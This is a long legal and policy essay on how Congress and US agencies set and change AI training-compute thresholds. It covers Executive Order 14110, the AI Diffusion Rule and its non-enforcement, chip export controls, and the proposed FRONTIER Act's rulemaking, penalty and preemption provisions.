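None of these three views would give domestic AI rules extra latitude. Kavanaugh's exception would not cover them, and Gorsuch would ask which of the president's own powers was involved. Thomas's view is much worse for an AI agency. He includes rules for interstate trade, enforced by fines or imprisonment, among the powers that Congress cannot delegate even unambiguously. An agency that set safety duties for American developers and fined those who broke them would seem to fall squarely within that ban.

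But a domestic agency probably does not need the extra latitude. In *Hampton*, Taft justified the flexible tariff by reasoning that if Congress could state a general rule for domestic railroad rates and leave the figures to the Interstate Commerce Commission, it could do the same for customs duties. The intelligible-principle test therefore never depended on tariffs' connection to foreign affairs, and the Court has since applied it to air pollution and, in *Consumers' Research*, to telephone subsidies. All six justices in the *Consumers' Research* majority were still on the Court when it decided the later tariff case.

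Foreign affairs may still explain why Congress could give so little guidance in the 1934 Act on choosing a rate within the permitted range. Congress could not sensibly fix the size of each cut, because it depended on what another government offered in return. An agency that changes a compute threshold is not bargaining with anyone, so Congress can tell it what to consider, such as test results, the number of firms affected and the cost of compliance, and a court may expect Congress to do so.

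Controls on AI exports are a harder case. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) applies Gorsuch's reasoning to the restrictions on advanced chips that the Biden administration introduced in 2022. The president has no power of his own to stop a company from selling a commercial product abroad, so controls on civilian chips depend on the statute. For chips with clear military uses, he can plausibly cite his responsibility for national defense. The same computing threshold might therefore be easier to defend legally when it limits exports of military technology than when it decides which American developers must publish a safety plan. Del Terzo also warns that Barrett's approach, which is harder to predict, may prevail over Gorsuch's.

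### What an explicit power would settle

Suppose Congress sets a threshold at 10^26 FLOP and authorizes an agency to raise or lower it by rule. If the agency then raised it to 3 × 10^26, nobody could seriously claim that Congress never considered whether an agency should change the number. That would remove most of the major questions problem, even if billions of dollars depended on the change. Congress would not need to use particular words. Gorsuch wrote that "monetary exactions on foreign imports" would have authorized tariffs just as well as the word "tariff". The proposed FRONTIER Act expressly grants a power to raise its thresholds, so it is much less vulnerable to a major questions challenge than a general instruction to protect the public from dangerous technology would be.

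In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the FCC's authority to "modify" the requirement that telephone companies file their rates did not let it abolish the requirement for most of them. An AI agency with explicit power to "adjust" a training-compute threshold would face the same objection if it replaced compute with a test of what models can do, or raised the threshold so high that the law covered nobody. If Congress wants the agency to have those choices, it should list them separately.

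An agency that relies on an implied power takes a much larger risk. Kavanaugh's dissent sets out four things that courts have looked at in major questions cases:

- whether the agency has found a new power in an old statute
- how officials read the statute in the past
- whether the subject matches the agency's usual work
- whether the supposed authority sits in an obscure or cryptic provision

A compute threshold based on a statute from before large AI models would probably do badly on the history factor, even if it did well on the others. The agency could argue that the rule is not major because it affects only a few developers, and the developers would answer that it affects the most valuable part of the industry. Both arguments have some merit, so a firm deciding whether to train a model would have to wait for a court to decide.

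Even when Congress delegates power explicitly, people can disagree about what the words mean. Until 2024, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court also recognized that the best reading of some statutes is that Congress gave the agency discretion. Congress can do this by expressly authorizing an agency to define a term, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then determines the limits of the grant and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

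The difference could decide whether the law covers a particular model. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 FLOP for its main training run and another 3 × 10^25 for generating training examples and fine-tuning. The model would exceed the threshold if all 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP counted, but not if only the main run did. If the statute uses the words "training compute" without defining them, a judge will choose between the two readings, and may choose differently from the agency. If Congress authorizes the agency to define the term by rule, the judge should accept any well-reasoned definition within that authority.

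Judges can also save a delegation by reading it narrowly. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Kagan cited *Loper Bright* while interpreting the FCC's powers as fairly limited. The foundation is an advocacy group that favors a stricter nondelegation doctrine, but the point is useful to drafters because an agency can win the constitutional argument and still end up with less power than it thought it had.

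### Taking a power back

One practical reason Gorsuch gave for demanding clarity from Congress is that delegated power is hard to take back. An employer can withdraw an agent's authority if the agent goes too far, but Congress has to pass a new law to withdraw a power from the president, and the president can veto it. Congress can therefore delegate a power by simple majorities but may need two-thirds of both houses to recover it, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes.

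Kavanaugh was less worried, because either house can refuse to fund other things the president wants until he gives way. He pointed out that Congress has narrowed presidential powers before, as it did with surveillance in 1978. Funding is a poor way to correct an AI agency, though, because cutting its budget over a disliked threshold would also weaken enforcement of the duties Congress did like.

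Congress used to have a more precise tool. Many statutes let one or both houses cancel a particular use of a delegated power without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), immigration officials had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, and the House had voted to reverse their decision. The Supreme Court held that the House could not do this alone, because an act that changes people's legal rights has to pass both houses and go to the president. Justice White warned in dissent that the ruling would affect nearly 200 statutory provisions.

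The Court struck down the legislative veto in *Chadha* but left in place the officials' power to suspend deportations. Similarly, Congress had originally kept the right to end a national emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president. After *Chadha*, it changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Striking down a limit can thus leave an agency with more power than Congress meant to give it. A drafter can guard against this with a clause that ends the delegated power if a court strikes down the limit.

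The Congressional Review Act of 1996 partially replaces the old veto. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which then has a limited time to cancel each one by joint resolution. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority can pass it. But the president can veto it, and he will usually support a rule his own administration has just issued. Congress has mostly used the procedure to cancel the previous president's rules soon after a change of party in the White House.

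The procedure also suits a compute threshold badly because, after a disapproval, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorizes it. If Congress cancels an increase from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, it is unclear whether the agency could then try 3 × 10^26, or whether any increase would count as substantially the same. A cautious agency might leave the threshold unchanged for years. Still, the Congressional Review Act gives Congress a check on agencies that it does not have on the president, whom courts do not treat as an agency. If Congress let the president change a compute threshold by proclamation, as the 1934 Act let him change tariffs, neither the Congressional Review Act nor the normal notice-and-comment process would apply.

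Congress can avoid the veto problem by writing the limit into the original grant. It could let a large change take effect only if both houses approve it and the president signs, which is lawful because the approval is itself a law. This resembles the vote that Hiram Johnson wanted for each trade agreement in 1934, and it has the same disadvantage, because the agency could do nothing important without Congress. A sunset interferes less with the agency's work. When the term ends, either house can block renewal by declining to pass it, and the president has nothing to veto, so a single house regains roughly the control that *Chadha* took away. But a useful power can also lapse because Congress is slow to act, as the tariff power did for 88 days in 1949.

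## AI compute thresholds set under older statutes

Congress had still not passed a general AI safety statute by late 2026, so the first American compute thresholds came from the executive branch. The Biden administration set one under the Defense Production Act of 1950 and another under export-control law. Neither statute mentions training compute or limits how far officials may move a threshold. The Trump administration later dropped both thresholds without a vote in Congress.

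### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told developers of the largest AI models to report to the Commerce Department. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to let the president direct industry toward military needs. The act also lets the president demand information from companies to assess industries that national defense depends on, and the administration treated advanced AI as one of them.

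Developers had to report their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected their models' weights, the internal values that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The order did not require developers to pass a test or get permission to train, which kept it fairly close to what a power to collect information allows.

In his executive order, Biden told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until Commerce issued a definition, the figures in the order applied. Developers had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They had to report a cluster if its machines shared a fast network and could together perform more than 10^20 operations a second.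 At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs are slower. The government would normally have learned about the hardware before the model existed.

The order did not limit how far Commerce could raise or lower the thresholds. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have kept the 10^26 threshold for models, required quarterly reports, and raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after the order set the model threshold. Congress could not have used the Congressional Review Act against either the order or its revocation, because the law does not cover executive orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*.

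The 2018 renewal of the Defense Production Act set most of its powers to expire on September 30, 2025. But a renewal covers the whole act, so a member of Congress who opposed AI reporting would also have had to vote against the military's power to have its orders filled first. The sunset in the 1934 Act gave Congress more control because each renewal was a vote on a single program.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

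On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, Commerce introduced its second threshold in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president regulate exports of technology, mainly through Commerce. The rule took effect the same day, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

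Much of the rule was about chip exports, for which it sorted countries into three groups. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it exempted 18 allies, capped exports to about 120 countries and barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia. Commerce measured the chips in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, includes an exception for small orders that let a buyer in an eligible country receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equal to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, without an individual license.

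The rule also required a license to export the weights of models trained on 10^26 or more operations. The control covered weights produced abroad on American chips and fine-tuned versions of these models. Companies from allied countries could keep such weights in a secure facility in most of the world without a license. If a cloud provider helped a company from a non-allied country train a model above the threshold, Commerce wanted the provider to ask whether the company planned to export the model.

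The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, applies its control on model weights only to "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Commerce also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. The effective threshold rose whenever someone published a stronger open model, without an official deciding to raise it.

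This was a better formula than a threshold tied to the largest training run so far, because a developer can examine an open model but not a rival's private one. One odd consequence was that a Chinese company could loosen American export controls by publishing a good enough model. The formula also handled only one of the two drifts, because it could raise the threshold but never lower it.

### Non-enforcement

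Industry and several allied governments protested against the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also said it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. But Commerce did not issue a regulation to repeal it, so the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

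The Export Control Reform Act exempts export regulations from the usual notice-and-comment requirement, so a repeal of the rule could have taken effect the day Commerce published it.

Despite the delay, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that the rule was still legally in force and that the government has five years to bring a case, long enough for a new administration to decide to enforce it. The delay also made it unclear which older controls still applied. On May 31, 2026, Commerce had to issue guidance that companies still needed a license to send advanced chips to the foreign offices of Chinese firms. Greenberg Traurig (2026), another law firm, traces that requirement to November 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule existed.

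In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If so, Commerce should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, concluded that the announcement's blanket refusal to enforce was a rule that Commerce should have submitted. GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet open to review because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to carry it out.

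Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, and that the announcement was an early step toward a final regulation. It relied on a court test for when a company may sue over an agency's decision. GAO replied that this test applies to private lawsuits and does not affect Congress's power to review rules. It also found that the instruction was not preliminary, since Commerce had not asked for comments or published a draft.

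The harder question was whether a decision about enforcement changes anyone's legal rights. GAO had earlier decided that a Justice Department order to prosecute every illegal border crossing did not, because the crossings were already crimes. It decided the same about the Education Department's year of leniency on late student-loan payments, since borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. But when a credit union regulator stopped requiring some credit unions to report their overdraft fees, GAO treated that as a change in their obligations. It treated the AI announcement the same way, because Commerce was acting as though the license requirements no longer existed. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

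GAO could not make Commerce enforce the rule or submit the press release, but its opinion gave Congress a way to act. Congress can treat a GAO opinion as a substitute for the missing submission, and it first canceled an agency action this way in 2018 (Brannon and Carey, 2024, *Congressional Review Act*). No resolution against the AI announcement appears to have followed. Senators did introduce *S.J. Res. 112* (U.S. Senate, 2026) against a different Commerce decision, a one-year suspension of export controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies. Even a successful resolution against the AI announcement would have canceled the non-enforcement policy without requiring any official to bring a case.

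### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Commerce also changed its policy on which chips China could buy. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, recounts that in April 2025 the administration announced a ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing export thresholds. It reversed the ban a few months later, and in December it said it would allow the far more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the December decision into effect in January 2026. Officials had presumed they would deny licenses for these chips, but now they would decide case by case. China could buy up to half as many of each chip as American customers did, a limit Khawam puts at nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent.

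On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2, with one member voting present. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, sponsored the bill, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. As of early March, the bill still had to pass both houses, and two senators had announced plans for a Senate version.

Under the bill, Commerce would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing sales of chips like the H200 to China, Russia or several other countries. During that time, Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. This procedure is modeled on the one that the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 set up for large weapons sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law, but none has blocked a sale.

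Khawam thinks the weapons law works mainly because the State Department usually tells the committees about a sale before the formal notice and generally waits if a senior member objects. The law doesn't mention this informal practice, and the new bill doesn't require it either. An administration that opposes the bill would have little reason to adopt the practice, and Congress would then be left with a 30-day period and a resolution it could rarely pass.

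The bill would ban all licenses for more powerful chips. The ban would also cover any chip first sold after January 1, 2026, that was at least as powerful as those in the lower category. This would stop Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20.

The bill's technical thresholds would stay fixed for at least two years after the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping the US lead over China. Commerce could then change them by any amount if other agencies agreed, it consulted Congress 30 days ahead, and it found that the change would not harm national security. The 1934 Act, by contrast, gave the president a power he could use at once but capped each change at half of the existing tariff rate. The freeze would make the ban stricter over time, because a growing share of new chips would exceed the fixed thresholds.

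### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could get around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in other countries. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

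On November 19, 2026, Commerce narrowed this exception. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Commerce controls the chips according to how the data center will use them, and still does not treat the rental as an export. This approach is probably safer in court, because the statute clearly covers exports of chips and officials had read it for 17 years as excluding cloud services.

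"Large" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100 chips. At 16-bit precision and full theoretical speed, they would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule therefore reaches customers far too small to train a model that would have met the thresholds of 2023 and 2025. It measures hardware speed, as the supercomputer controls of the 1990s did, so faster chips will make it outdated in the same way.

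The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The Secretary of Commerce may add any other country after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule took effect on publication, with public comments due by January 19, 2027.

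The same document finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The compute threshold for that control had existed for 22 months, and Commerce had never enforced it. Congress can review the repeal, but a disapproval resolution cancels a whole rule, so restoring the weights control would also cancel the document's new restrictions on Chinese access to American chips, which few members would want.

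It isn't clear which department was responsible for the rule. Congress had told the president to act primarily through Commerce, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A company or a member of Congress with a complaint about the 12 million figure might not know whom to ask.

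### Accountability and flexibility

Courts offer little help when an agency stops enforcing a rule. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against states that used drugs for lethal injection, a purpose the agency had never approved. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. It left open an exception for an agency that abandons its statutory duties through a general policy, but no statute required Commerce to control model weights. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's export decisions from most ordinary court review.

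A lawsuit also requires someone who wants to sue and can show harm. A company that loses a sale because it needs a license can do so. When Commerce drops a safeguard, the companies that were subject to it are usually pleased, and members of the public can rarely prove that they personally face a greater risk. An AI law that lets an agency change a threshold would have the same problem whenever the agency kept the threshold unchanged but stopped checking who had crossed it.

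Export-control powers once had a sunset. The previous export-control statute expired in August 2001, but presidents kept the controls going until 2018 by declaring an emergency under IEEPA, the law Trump later used for tariffs. Congress then passed the Export Control Reform Act without an expiry date.

There is still a good case for broad powers. The Biden administration had a reporting threshold in place in 2023, when Congress was not close to passing one, and Commerce closed the remote-access gap on the day it published the rule. Khawam argues that a statutory ban reflects the threats of one moment and can outlast its reasons through legislative inertia. Khawam would therefore prefer notification and review even for the most powerful chips. If Congress had enacted the AI Diffusion Rule, its country caps might still apply despite allies' objections.

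This argument is strongest for technical corrections, such as covering a chip designed to fall just below a threshold. It is weaker for the reversals on sales to China, where the main dispute was about trade. Between April and December 2025, the administration decided it would rather allow the sales and collect a 25 percent tariff, even though the chips had not become less useful to the Chinese military.

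## The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, is the closest federal AI proposal to the 1934 grant. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the bill's compute threshold by regulation. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

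The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | publish and follow a safety framework; get an outside audit every year; register |
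| Very large | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | hire a licensed verifier to keep assessing its precautions |

The typeset bill prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations and would cover practically every AI model. The plain-text copy and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) both give 10^26.

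The total includes computation used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning. The definition does not mention computation used to generate training examples, so a judge might have to decide whether that counts.

The two higher tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that has spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework.

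### How a threshold would go up

Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, "by regulation increase" the compute threshold or any of the revenue and spending amounts. The Under Secretary would have to use notice and comment, and a higher threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published. It would apply only to obligations that arise from then on. A developer that failed to report an incident in March would still owe a penalty even if a new threshold exempted the developer in September.

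The official must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to leave out the rest. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The official must consider algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of training, inflation, and the effect on regulated companies. The bill gives much more guidance than the 1934 Act gave the president on choosing a rate, and it should easily satisfy the intelligible-principle test.

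The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and the reasons for it. This means the Under Secretary must explain even a decision to leave the thresholds unchanged, whereas the 1934 Act did not require presidents to explain why they left a high duty in place.

The 180-day delay is a little odd, because waiting periods usually give firms time to prepare for new burdens, and a higher threshold only removes existing ones. But the delay would give Congress time to use the Congressional Review Act before any developer stopped complying.

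Section 3(f) does not limit the size of an increase, so the Under Secretary could raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^29 in one regulation if the evidence supported it. Unlike the president's power under the 1934 Act, this power has no size limit or sunset, but it only allows increases.

The section mistakenly refers to definitions by letter, although the bill numbers them. The letters match the order of the definitions ("frontier model" is the twelfth, and the section calls it "l"), so a court could probably work out what Congress meant. Congress should still correct the references, because the main legal advantage of this grant of power is that it is explicit.

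### The ban on lowering a threshold

Suppose developers once needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP to build a model with some dangerous ability, and better algorithms reduce this to 7 × 10^25. The Under Secretary has to take algorithmic efficiency into account, and would now need a lower threshold to cover dangerous models. But section 3(f) allows only increases. The Under Secretary could publish a decision not to raise the threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

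Any compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Raising it can exempt more harmless models, but it can't cover any of the dangerous ones that were missed. The bill's instruction to cover dangerous models can therefore only be a reason not to raise the threshold. The bill also does not specify how many harmless models the official should keep covered to avoid missing a dangerous one.

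A model below the threshold would also generally fall outside the bill's emergency powers, which apply to frontier models. The exception is that an emergency order against a frontier model normally also covers modified versions of it and later models trained largely on its outputs, whatever their size. This would cover some distilled models, but only after the government had acted against the original.

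The bill does not make clear whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase, though one more sentence would settle the question. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, treats repealing a rule as a form of rulemaking, so the Under Secretary could argue that repealing an increase restores the original threshold of 10^26. A developer that would have to comply again could answer that Congress authorized only increases. If the developer won, only Congress could lower a threshold that an official had raised too far.

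Trahan's summary doesn't explain why the bill lets an agency raise thresholds but not lower them. The most likely reason is to reassure start-ups and universities that an agency will not extend the law to them later. Companies are also more likely to sue over new duties than over exemptions. These are good reasons to be cautious about lowering thresholds, but the bill could have allowed small reductions, or reductions that Congress had to approve.

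The one-way power makes more sense for the dollar amounts. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years, so the law would gradually cover smaller companies. The Under Secretary could offset this by raising the amount. Congress never provided for such adjustments to the tariff duties it had fixed in dollars. However, the Under Secretary could not lower the revenue requirement to cover the laboratory that spends $20 billion and sells nothing.

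### The power over duties

The bill gives the same official much more freedom over what developers must do. Under section 3(b), the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for large developers' safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

| | Thresholds | Framework requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | increases only | whatever is "necessary or appropriate" |
| Review | at least every two years | at least every year |
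| Published reasons for leaving them unchanged | required | not required |
| Delay before a change takes effect | at least 180 days | normally at least 30 days |
| Sunset | none | none |

The requirements must address nine subjects, including how a developer protects its model weights and how it decides whether to release a model. The official may add others, but the main limit is the definition of a framework, which covers protocols for dealing with catastrophic risk. A requirement about copyright would fall outside it.

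The power's reach depends on what counts as a minimum requirement. On a narrow reading, the Under Secretary could make a company explain when it would stop a training run. On a broad reading, the Under Secretary could make it commit to stopping whenever a model passed a particular test. Since developers must follow the frameworks they publish, the broad reading would in effect let the Under Secretary decide when training has to stop. That reading has a reasonable chance in court because the word "appropriate" is flexible.

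The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow", which describes section 3(f) better than section 3(b). The Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold under section 3(f), even from 10^26 to 9 × 10^25, but could rewrite the safety requirements for every large developer each year under section 3(b). Congress could restrict the power to rewrite them by limiting the requirements to a fixed list of subjects or making them expire unless it renewed them.

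For very large developers, the bill relies partly on private verifiers that the Under Secretary licenses. A verifier must report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions achieve an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as making a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier, and then the official who approves its methods, must therefore weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of mass casualties. The bill gives no guidance on how much risk a given benefit can justify.

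The verifier makes recommendations but cannot impose penalties itself, so the arrangement resembles the one the Supreme Court accepted in *Consumers' Research*. A developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations. It can be penalized for failing to respond, but the bill contains no express penalty for failing to carry out the recommendations. Licensed verifiers would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed.

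The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in its list of definitions and lets the Secretary of Commerce fill it without Senate confirmation. The Constitution requires confirmation for the most senior federal officers, and a company challenging a regulation could argue that this official is one of them. The office would have to complete three sets of regulations within 180 days, although a single rulemaking can take years. The bill funds the register of developers through fees but provides no other money for the office.

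### Penalties and emergency orders

Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continued. The US Attorney General could sue to collect it, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the relevant reports. This would make it harder for the federal government to drop a safeguard by not enforcing it, as the Commerce Department did with the AI Diffusion Rule. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could file its own case and pursue it slowly.

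The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges until the Secretary issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time. Developers could challenge final orders in the federal district court in Washington. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

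The Secretary could not let a provisional order lapse and then issue a similar one on the same facts. Section 122 of the tariff laws is unclear on whether this is allowed. Congress would receive each order within three days but would not vote on whether to continue it.

The bill has no special court procedure for threshold regulations, so challengers would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. People with reason to object to a higher threshold would rarely be able to sue, as with Commerce's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

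The drafters tried to stop the executive from switching to another statute, as it has done with tariffs. Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency section. But an official could still try to restrict the same model on other grounds, such as espionage. Raising the compute threshold would also weaken this protection, because models below the new threshold would no longer be frontier models, and older statutes might again apply to them.

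### State laws and a higher threshold

The bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The bill may not block those laws, however, because a state could argue that the obligations in its existing law are not "new". States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and enforce general laws.

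The ban on state rules protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size, including models below the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary, an appointed official, issued a single regulation raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would lose its federal safeguards, and states still could not impose their own in those three areas. Congress could avoid this gap by blocking state rules only for models that remain above the federal threshold.

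### From the June draft to the November revisions

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June 2026. The draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have let Commerce set minimum quality standards, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes. That power was the forerunner of section 3(b) of the FRONTIER Act.

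The most disputed part of the draft was its effect on state law. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, with a three-year sunset. The sunset applied to this restriction on the states, whereas the one in the 1934 Act applied to the executive's power.

LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. The group wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers. Industry critics objected to the bill's audit rules, which one of them called an "aggressive auditing regime" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

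The sponsors responded with the FRONTIER Act after about seven weeks of feedback. Charlie Bullock of LawAI and Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, praised the bill in a Trahan press release copied by Capitol Releases, though both still wanted changes.

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws than the June draft. The draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. That law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because it is not about catastrophic risk. But the Act's restriction of state law would be permanent, while the draft's would have expired after three years.

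The sponsors also dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers against retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This slightly overstates the gap, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But the bill provides no similar channel for other violations and does not stop a company from firing an employee who makes a report.

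On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions add corrective orders, require Senate confirmation for the head of the office, and preserve stronger state laws. Corrective orders could let the government act when a developer ignores a verifier's advice. Preserving stronger state laws would matter most if the Under Secretary raised the threshold, because a state could then keep its own safeguards for models that lost federal ones.

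H.R. 9925 has not become law. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its supporters will probably have to introduce it again.

### Other federal designs

On the day Trahan released her update, three other House members published an outline of the rival SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power over dangerous models. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would set "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections. Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes", but the announcement does not explain who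 would adapt it or within what limits. Targeted News Service reports that the sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2.

Two older proposals differ widely in how much power over thresholds they would have delegated. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have given an administrator "full power" to modify them. The agency could then have adjusted the thresholds for both kinds of drift, but the bill relied on the administrator's judgment far more than section 3(f) does. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a Senate bill from the previous U.S. Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office but left the thresholds to legislators, with Commerce recommending changes.

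In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft.

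In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter plan. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To enforce that wait, an official would need to decide which models were "much stronger", which is harder than counting operations. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

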